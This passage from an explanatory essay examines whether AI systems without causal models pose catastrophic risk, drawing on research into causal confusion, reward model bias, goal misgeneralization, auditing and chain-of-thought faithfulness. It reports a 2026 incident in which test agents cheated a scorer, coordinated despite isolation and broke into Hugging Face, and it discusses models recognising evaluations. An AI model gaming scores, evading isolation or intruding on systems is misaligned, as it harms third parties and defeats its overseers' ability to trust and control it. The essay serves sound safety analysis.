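An AI's users, such as the dictators Pearl worries about, can do the planning for it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy, and that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. Even an AI that is good only at immediate tasks, which need no world model, could look for software flaws for such users. This could lead to catastrophe if the users' own plan is good enough. For instance, rulers might use AI surveillance to make their power permanent, though humanity as a whole would lose its influence only if they did so worldwide. But an AI that understands less also adds less to what its users could do without it.

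Trial and error can also take the place of understanding. A virus has no model of anything, yet natural selection has made some viruses very good at spreading. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found a similar effect in machine learning. Their program repeatedly guessed two random numbers that each averaged 0, so the intended solution was to guess 0 for both. But whenever its second guess was above 0.5, the first number stopped varying in the next round, which made it easy to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing 0 for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number reduces this to about 1.25.

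When ordinary training adjusted the program using only its current error, the program learned the intended solution. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These programs often learned to make the numbers easier to predict, although nothing in them represented the later effects of their guesses. In a simulated news service, the same method produced faster and larger changes in users' interests. Regularly moving programs between environments prevented the problem in the guessing game but not in the news service.

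Selection of this kind needs many attempts with feedback, but a catastrophe such as an AI takeover would happen only once, so there would be no earlier successes to select from. Trial and error is therefore more likely to cause serious accidents than a catastrophe. It could still contribute to a catastrophe if each small step were rewarded, as when a system gradually makes people more dependent on it, or if the AI could practice in a realistic simulation.

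Causal knowledge copied from text does not have this problem, because people have already made the attempts. Text describes frauds, propaganda campaigns, cyberattacks and wars, along with why they succeeded or failed. An AI that imitated these descriptions could do harm on the scale of past disasters. But no text describes a successful world takeover, so an AI would have to combine what it had copied in an unprecedented situation, where patchy causal knowledge is most likely to fail. An AI that relied on copying alone would thus be more likely to cause a disaster that humanity survives, unless some known kind of harm could now spread much further.

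An AI needs the least understanding to cause a catastrophe when people have already given it authority over something critical. A program that only recognizes patterns on radar could start a nuclear war if leaders allowed it to launch missiles by itself. That war would be a catastrophe in the strict sense only if the survivors could not rebuild. Faulty software that would cause a serious accident in one power grid could do far more damage if most of the world's grids used it.

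Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower process, in which people hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer realistically take them back. Institutions that delegate decisions may still keep the power to replace the AI, and obvious mistakes caused by poor causal knowledge would give them a reason to use it. The risk is greater if the AI works well for years and the gaps in its causal knowledge appear only after people have come to depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate probabilities, and they insist that each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence.

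### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most to drive the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

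The agents were working on computer security problems, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed were among the hardest 22 percent. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the required answers without solving the problems. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly, which is why they described it as "causal". METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

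As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented this check. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed. They were capable but had a wrong model of what their score depended on, a case that Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover.

The agents certainly had some causal knowledge. They ran experiments on the test system, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The incident is therefore poor evidence about what an AI with no causal model could do, but much better evidence against the idea that gaps in causal knowledge keep AI agents from causing large-scale harm. These agents had a serious gap and still coordinated an attack on another company.

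The result was a serious security breach but nowhere near a catastrophe. Hugging Face's early statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent a worse outcome. METR found that the agents' activity wound down after many of their runs ended on July 12, for reasons it could not determine. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20, after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and made it public.

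The agents were trying to get a passing score, which did not require lasting control over anything, so the incident provides little evidence about whether similar agents could take over against determined resistance. METR's account of why they broke in also has limits. It rests largely on the agents' written reasoning, and to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. If the account is right, a more accurate belief about the scorer would have removed the main reason for the break-in, although the agents would probably still have cheated on the test.

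## How does causal confusion lead an AI to pursue the wrong goal?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were wrong about what their score depended on. Training can build a longer-lasting mistake of this kind into an AI. In causal confusion, the AI relies on a feature that accompanies the right action or the reward but does not cause it. The farm controller that holds up the barometer's needle is an example.

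### Copying an expert

Early work on causal confusion concerned programs that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) imagines two programs learning to drive. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. The first program can learn to brake when the light is on, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. But the light is an effect of braking, so if the program waits for the light when it drives by itself, it never brakes. The second program drives better with less information, because it has to watch for pedestrians.

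Ordinary tests would hardly reveal the mistake. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes ten times, for ten frames each time. A program that brakes whenever the light is already on differs from the driver only in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it. It is right in 980 frames, or 98 percent. But if the program drives the car itself and starts with the light off, it never brakes.

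The brake light was an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues found the same effect in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained programs to copy an expert in two versions of each task. In one version, the program could also see the expert's previous action, which appeared as a small number on the screen in the Atari games. Programs in both versions predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, the programs that couldn't see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that could see it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the program that saw the previous action played worse than the other program, even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

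De Haan and colleagues also cited another team's experiment in a realistic driving simulator. A program that could see the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that couldn't, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. This is weaker evidence than the game experiments because the collision counts varied widely and the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

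To remedy this, they used interventions to find out which features matter. Each feature in the program's view may or may not influence the expert, so n features give 2ⁿ possibilities, or about a billion for the 30 features they used in Pong. They trained one network with random sets of features hidden, so that it could act using any set of features. Then they let it play with different sets and used its scores to estimate how much each feature helped. In the control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In Pong and one other Atari game, it recovered all the performance lost to the extra number.

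The method requires acting in the environment or asking the expert new questions, and asking the expert didn't work in the Atari games. It also performed worse when each input mixed several features. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) pointed out that the method had succeeded only in simplified environments where researchers had added the misleading feature themselves, and offered a more specialized remedy for programs that repeat their previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead looked for inputs the program should ignore by varying the system's starting state, which engineers can usually control.

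These remedies have not solved the general problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and gives recent examples, including general-purpose robot programs that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Each example has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert during training, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. Some researchers instead attribute the failures to small errors that take a program into situations the expert never recorded. The two explanations are compatible, since the imagined driver fails because its own driving affects when the light comes on.

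*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that causal confusion can cause a complete failure to learn purposeful behavior, or it can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. A car that never brakes is an example of the first, since it is dangerous but isn't working toward anything. An agent is more likely to pursue the wrong goal when the confusion affects the reward it learns to maximize.

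### Rewards learned from preferences

Engineers often can't write a formula for what they want. Instead, they collect judgments about which of two examples is better and train a reward model to predict those judgments. The reward model gives examples A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers B is

e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Engineers then train an agent to get the highest possible score from the reward model.

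In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues tested this procedure on three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons per task from a known true reward so they could check what went wrong.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
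|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models also gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so more training on the learned reward would not have fixed the behavior. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the comparisons, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward. Spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the comparisons, so this weak correlation outweighed everything else.

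The feeding robot's reward model favored moving the spoon toward the patient's mouth and then past it, behind the head. In a simplified version, let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimeters, negative when the spoon is behind it. A correct score would be −|d|, but the flawed reward model uses −d. The two scores are equal whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth, so comparing ordinary feeding attempts cannot reveal the flaw. When the spoon is 20 centimeters behind the mouth, the correct score is −20, but the flawed score is +20, higher than the 0 it gives for a spoon in the mouth.

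Removing features that had no effect on the reward helped the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose problem involved the spoon's position, which does affect the reward. In another test, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's input. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 percent. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited input succeeded 99 percent of the time. The input was therefore sufficient for feeding a patient, and the failure came from the learned reward.

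### Reward models for chatbots

Chatbot developers use the same method when they train language models on human feedback. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. All five were biased by response length, though in different directions. The oldest favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had tried to remove that bias, were less likely to choose a correct answer when it was long. All five also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an admission of uncertainty.

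To test for flattery, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The researchers reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and position by finding and removing the corresponding pattern in a reward model's internal activity. This did not work for flattery, because any change that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks.

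Fixing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for long responses. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. The same training without the penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy. One likely reason is that shorter answers leave less room for doubts and qualifications, and reward models give confident answers higher scores.

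Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a fix that removes a bias from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward of every response in the set. After training, the language model may produce responses unlike those in the test, and its behavior then is what matters. None of 30 published works on such fixes reported the evidence needed to establish that a bias was gone and had not been replaced by another.

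Some researchers have tried to give reward models a better causal basis. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't, and reports that its reward model became much less sensitive to length and flattery. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also reports less sensitivity to length. These results are encouraging, but by Lamparth and colleagues' standard, a reward model that is less sensitive to known biases may still have shifted to some other feature. They also note that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features cause people's judgments.

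The harms measured in these experiments are modest. An overconfident chatbot that flatters its users can mislead many people, but that is far less serious than an AI takeover. The experiments are better evidence about the mechanism than about catastrophic harm, since they show that training can push an AI toward a feature that nobody meant to reward.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in a new situation. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently. In goal misgeneralization, it remains competent but pursues a proxy goal that correlated with the intended goal in training.

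Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it and continued skillfully to the end. The coin still had some influence, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

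The agent might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall that the coin had always been next to. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. It had learned a different proxy for the coin than the part that chooses the agent's actions.

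In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, although the reward in training had favored neither color nor shape.

In a third game, the agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

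In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, but the researchers knew which correlation to break. The required percentage also varies. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three similar games and included some levels in which the true goal and the proxy required different behavior. Such levels had to make up about 1 percent of the training levels in one game and about 10 percent in the other two.

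Their first theorem shows why a few such levels may not be enough. Let α be the proportion of training levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy, and let ε be how far below the best possible average reward an agent can be when training stops. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and α ≤ ε, training can end with an agent that fully pursues the proxy. For example, suppose training stops once the agent's average reward is within 0.05 of the best possible. If the coin moves in 2 percent of levels, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.02, so training can stop. If the coin moves in 10 percent of levels and the agent gets nothing in them, it loses 0.10 and needs more training. The theorem shows that the agent could learn the wrong goal, but not that it will.

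Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary keeps choosing levels where ignoring it lowers the agent's score. They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot misgeneralize in any mixture of the available levels. In practice, their versions of the method usually did better than ordinary training but still failed when the useful levels were very rare. One version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because it had no reliable estimate of the best possible score. The method also requires a reward that is correct in the unusual levels, which designers may not have.

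The wrong goals that agents learn can be consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find colored shapes in mazes, then let them choose between pairs of objects, most of which they had never trained on. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color, the opposite of Langosco and colleagues' result, so neither experiment supports a general rule about which feature an agent will learn. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal, so a developer who retrains a system cannot assume that the new goal has replaced the old one.

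### Planning with a flawed model

An AI that plans with a world model, as LeCun proposes, can be misdirected even if its stated objective is correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that the search for the best plan can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Suppose a planner can choose a familiar plan worth 1, whose value its model predicts exactly, or an unfamiliar plan worth 0. The model's errors about unfamiliar plans are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With one unfamiliar plan, the chance that its predicted value is above 1 is about 16 percent. With ten, the chance that at least one looks better than the familiar plan is 82 percent, and with a hundred it is nearly certain. The model's predictions are right on average for each plan,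 but choosing the plan with the highest prediction favors those the model overestimates.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a planner as "an adversarial consumer of its own model". *CriticJEPA* (2026) compares the way a planner exploits its model's errors to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an image classifier. This is a more serious problem for LeCun's guardrails than an occasional bad prediction. If a household robot compares thousands of routes, it will tend to favor those on which its model fails to predict a child, because they avoid the guardrail's penalty.

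A plan can also make the model wrong by changing how people behave. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points to the Lucas critique in economics, according to which a policy designed with a model of past behavior can fail when people adapt to the policy.

One remedy is to penalize uncertain plans. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several methods that do this or keep the agent away from situations its model has little data on. In the example above, subtracting 2 from the predicted value of each of the ten unfamiliar plans would reduce the chance of a bad choice from 82 percent to about 1 percent. But the planner has to identify which predictions are unreliable, and it will also reject some unfamiliar plans that are better.

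How much planners exploit their models varies. In a simulated navigation task, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner overestimated its returns, by about 2.1 points for 10-step plans and 2.5 for 30-step plans. The overestimates were similar across planners, and the likely cause was how their shared model had learned to estimate value. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small errors on a simple balancing task, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Frequent replanning can correct early mistakes, but not if the first step is irreversible.

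### Knowing the world and knowing the goal

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how its environment works, and its goals to understanding the reward. An agent may learn one without the other.

| | Has learned what the reward depends on | Has learned a proxy instead |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands how its environment works** | Success: a CoinRun agent that trained with some coins in random places reaches the coin. | Goal misgeneralization: a CoinRun agent that always found the coin at the end of the level runs past it. |
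| **Misunderstands how its environment works** | Capability failure: a robot that should avoid obstacles drives into one that its world model has lost track of. | Usually ineffective: a driving program that waits for its own brake light never brakes. |

People disagree about the missing causal model largely because they are thinking of different parts of this table. Those who find it reassuring expect AI to stay in the bottom row, where its plans fail, while those who find it alarming worry about the top right, where an AI can skillfully pursue something nobody wanted. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capability failure can only cause accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. The harm in either case also depends on what the agent controls.

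An AI that knew nothing about causes would be in the bottom right, so that claim supports the reassuring reading better than the warning one. On the warning reading, the most dangerous AI is one that understands the world well but is mistaken about the reward.

Training can easily produce this combination. A CoinRun agent that misjudges a jump loses the reward at once, wherever the coin is. If it ignores the coin and runs to the end of the level, it loses nothing as long as the coin is there. Training therefore corrects its mistakes about jumping but not its mistake about the goal. This difference can continue after training. A robot that misjudges a door gets feedback when it pushes the door, but a CoinRun agent that reaches the end of the level gets no sign that it should have stopped for the coin.

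Learning more about the world could therefore move an agent from the bottom right of the table to the top right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a similar concern, that making agents more competent in new situations without also correcting their goals could make outcomes worse. Whether stronger systems also tend to learn better goals is a separate question.

The two kinds of knowledge are partly linked. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that set targets for themselves. These agents need knowledge of the world to judge whether a target is reachable, and an agent that judges badly may adopt a target it should have rejected. Similarly, in model exploitation, errors in a planner's predictions about the world can lead it to pursue outcomes that its objective would not favor if the predictions were right.

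It can also be hard to tell from behavior which kind of knowledge is missing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a collision alone doesn't show whether a robot's observations, predictions, objective or controls failed first. Langosco and colleagues used an agent's path to estimate the probability that it was heading for some goal rather than following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, the estimate was above 99.9 percent for an agent heading for the wrong square and about 7 percent for an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

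Even when an agent clearly has a goal, its actions may fit more than one explanation. The agent that collected too many keys might have learned to value keys for themselves, or it might have been acting as if more chests were coming. Researchers could investigate this by training it on levels where chests run out early, then testing it on levels with keys but no chests. If it correctly predicted that no chests would appear and still collected every key, a mistaken belief about chests could not explain its behavior.

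## Is an AI without a causal model harder to predict and explain?

Several explanations fit the behavior of the agent that collected too many keys, and people who are alarmed by the lack of a causal model expect such cases to be common. When they call an AI opaque, they may mean that it cannot say why it acted, that people cannot work out why it acted, or that people cannot predict what it will do in a new situation. An AI can have one of these problems without the others. The hay controller that misunderstands barometers cannot say anything, but an engineer who reads its rule, which is to cover the hay whenever the needle is low, can explain all its past choices and predict all its future ones. A chatbot can give fluent reasons for an answer it reached in some other way.

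### Forecasting from past behavior

Engineers who cannot read an AI's rule have to rely on a record of its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much can be learned from such a record. They assume that the AI acts as if it had a structural causal model, with an equation for each variable, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility in that model. They also assume that the model is right about the effects of each action in the training environment. An observer can see the AI's choices in that environment and their results, but not the model.

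In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also influences. In training, 40 percent of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment A cures half of these patients and B cures all of them. Across all patients, A cures 40 percent and B cures 60 percent, so the AI prefers B. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at that level. Two causal models fit the training data equally well but lead to opposite choices:

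| Causal model the AI may have learned | Expected cures with A | Expected cures with B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second model | 80% | 40% | A |

Both models fit because nobody has seen how the other 60 percent of patients respond to treatment when their blood pressure is at that level. The 40 percent contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's average advantage across all patients, and the other 60 percent could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The AI may therefore believe that B's overall advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

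The range would be narrower if the training data covered more of the new situation. Suppose 80 percent of patients already had that blood pressure, and B's advantage among them was worth 0.4. The range would then be 0.2 to 0.6, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose B.

Bellot and colleagues also calculated what happens to the original example under weaker assumptions:

| What the observer can assume | Possible advantage of B over A, in the AI's view |
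|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the training data exactly | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs match the training data approximately | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of cures | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| Blood pressure has changed in some unknown way | −1 to 1 |

The last row holds for any training data. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, no record of the AI's past behavior can rule out any choice. The observer can narrow the range of possible choices by watching the AI in several environments or by knowing part of the causal structure.

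The AI in this example has a causal model and is right about everything in its training environment, yet an observer cannot predict its next choice. An AI with no causal model would be no harder to predict in the original example, because the observer could not rule out any choice anyway. It would be harder to predict in the version where 80 percent of patients already had the right blood pressure. There the observer could rule out A for an AI with a causal model, but an AI whose choices did not follow from any consistent set of causal beliefs might still choose it. So when observers have only a record of an AI's choices, lacking a causal model makes the AI harder to predict mainly in situations similar to those in the record.

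Observers can predict an AI much better if they know that it adapts competently, know its goal and understand the environment themselves. They can then work out which treatment is best and expect the AI to choose it. This is the strongest reason to think that causal knowledge makes an AI more predictable, but this way of predicting is least useful where the AI understands more than the observers do.

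Some questions about motives are also impossible to answer from a record. A hospital might ask whether the AI believes a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues proved that the record is always compatible with the AI believing that group membership makes no difference and with it believing that it makes a large one.

### Extracting a causal model as an audit

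AI systems can now predict or control things that people do not fully understand, such as the biochemistry of proteins. Richens and Everitt argue that if a controller is capable and robust enough, people can always extract an interpretable causal model of whatever it controls, using the points at which it switches from one choice to another. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, another version of their paper on multi-step goals, that their own method for extracting a world model needs no access to the AI's internal workings. The method also works best on AIs that are good at long tasks, whose plans people most need to check.

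An auditor cannot extract an accurate causal model from an AI that lacks one. The agents hardest to audit by this method are therefore those that are capable in familiar conditions but not robust. People have reason to deploy them because they are competent, but an auditor cannot infer from that competence what they would do if conditions changed.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit agents with patchy knowledge. The auditor examines one small piece of the environment at a time, such as how often a door opens when a robot pushes it. It gives the agent goals that depend only on that piece and certifies the piece if the agent's choices fit the true probability. In the paper's example, for goals with 100 steps, the error on certified pieces was guaranteed to be at most 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem.

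They also tested an agent with an incomplete model of a 625-cell maze. When they put a key and a door in certified places, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper in places that had failed certification, it often got stuck going in circles. The agent planned with an explicit map, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on a large neural network.

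Outside the certified pieces, an extracted model can be misleading. Lu and colleagues proved that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behavior would be good. For example, a robot that keeps driving into a wall would be behaving sensibly if the wall had a door there, so an auditor who assumed the robot was competent might add a door to the map. To avoid this mistake, the auditor must already know the true probabilities or have good estimates of them. People can therefore use the method to check whether an AI understands something they already understand, but not to learn a subject they don't know, such as biochemistry, from the AI.

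Extraction also requires knowing the AI's goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that the same behavior is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a world model. The hay controller's switch at q = 0.828 implies that it puts the chance of a storm at 0.275, but only if covered hay is worth 0.6 to it. If it has learned to value covered hay at 0.7, the same switch implies that it puts the chance at about 0.15. An auditor who assumes that an AI has the intended goal may therefore attribute false beliefs to it when it has accurate beliefs and a proxy goal. Goal misgeneralization, one of the main things an audit should detect, would then make the audit unreliable.

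Even successful extraction doesn't show that the agent uses the extracted model to plan. The method can also miss knowledge in an agent that understands its environment well but plans badly. And the theorems assume that the auditor can learn the agent's exact policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many trials an auditor would need if each one revealed only a single, partly random choice.

### Simple systems and systems that recognize tests

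A system that relies on simple correlations may be easier to test than one that understands causes. A thermostat connected to a cooler instead of a heater fails because it has no model of what its output does, but anyone who knows how it works can predict the failure. People can also contain such a system by controlling its inputs. For example, if they keep the hay controller away from the barometer, it can't hold the needle up.

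An AI with better causal knowledge might understand that its behavior in a test affects whether people deploy it. If it can also tell when someone is testing it, the calculation from the medical example would give a range of possible preferences from −1 to 1, so the tests alone could not rule out any choice in real use. This is because the blood pressure level in that example was present in 40 percent of the records, while "nobody is testing me" would be true in none of the test records.

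This possibility has come up in practice. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda discusses Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested.

However, the thermostat is easy to predict because it is simple, not because it lacks a causal model. Worden's enormous multiplication table has no causal model either, and nobody can predict its errors without checking every entry. A large neural network that relied only on correlations might use millions of them. Current AI systems may be hard to predict both because they know enough about causes to reason about their testers and because they don't know enough to be reliable in new situations. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face reasoned at length about a check that did not exist.

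### Whether stated reasons match the real causes

Language models can describe their reasons in words, and many write out a chain of thought, the steps they produce while working toward an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats these steps as an explanation only if they affect the conclusion and include every critical cause of it. A model might justify a diagnosis with sound medical reasoning but leave out a spurious feature that determined its answer.

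*Lie to Me* (2026) describes one way to test this. Researchers give a model a hint, such as a statement that an authority favors a particular answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reasoning models mentioned the hints they followed less than 20 percent of the time. Later results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 openly available models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and training methods predicted faithfulness better than size did.

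Researchers can also cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the altered steps probably didn't matter. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier work found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This makes the hint results somewhat less worrying, because following a hint takes no written reasoning, whereas a complicated harmful plan probably would, unless the model could do the work internally.

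Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether explanations help an observer forecast what a model will do. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then asked about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. Other AI models tried to predict the second answer, with and without the explanation of the first. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation provided:

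(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raised accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. The actual results ranged from 11 to 37 percent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human participants as well as AI judges, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

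Some explanations made forecasts worse. Depending on the model, between about 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

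Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the Claude 4.5 models, the improvement fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 percent, and the drops for the other families were similarly small. The difference is evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about itself that another model's explanations don't. But most of the improvement came from information that another model could provide without access to the first one's workings.

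An explanation of this kind is a causal claim about the AI. If a model predicts heart disease "because of the patient's age", changing the age should change the prediction. To explain itself reliably, an AI therefore needs a causal model of its own decisions, which it could lack even if it understood medicine perfectly. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, larger models gave more useful explanations in some model families, but the leading commercial models showed no clear trend, and more reasoning helped little. *Position* (2026) suggests training this ability directly, by changing the factors that a model's explanation presents as decisive and rewarding the model when its answers change as the explanation implies.

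These tests mostly involved models with no obvious reason to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes average cases and may not give enough assurance when a single failure could be disastrous.

### Experiments inside the network

Engineers with access to an AI's network can experiment on it instead of relying on the AI's account of itself. They can run the network again on the same input with one internal value changed, whereas nobody can repeat the evening of a headache without the aspirin. Such experiments are possible whether or not the network has a causal model of the world.

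Interpretability researchers often start with a probe, a simple formula that reads some feature from the network's internal activity. In Levine's example, a probe might detect that the subject of a sentence beginning "The keys on the table" is plural. But the feature a probe detects may have no influence on what the network does next. To test whether it does, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace the relevant part of the activity with its value from a different input, such as a sentence about a single key, and see whether the network becomes less likely to continue with "are".

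Interventions like this have identified causes of behavior that matters for safety. Levine describes research in which a single pattern of activity controlled whether several publicly released chatbots refused a request. Adding the pattern made them refuse, and subtracting it made them comply. In much smaller networks, researchers have worked out entire algorithms. One network learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, as on a clock, by representing the numbers as positions on circles.

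Knowing which algorithm a network uses helps predict its behavior as well as explain it. Several algorithms may fit the training data equally well but give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, as the medical AI's two possible causal models did. Researchers who find out which one the network uses could predict answers that they couldn't predict from its past behavior alone.

Nobody can yet do this for a whole leading model. Levine calls current attempts to steer models by changing their internal activity "often brittle and unreliable", and says that safety practice still depends on reading chains of thought, even though new models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

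## Does the danger fade as AI systems gain causal knowledge?

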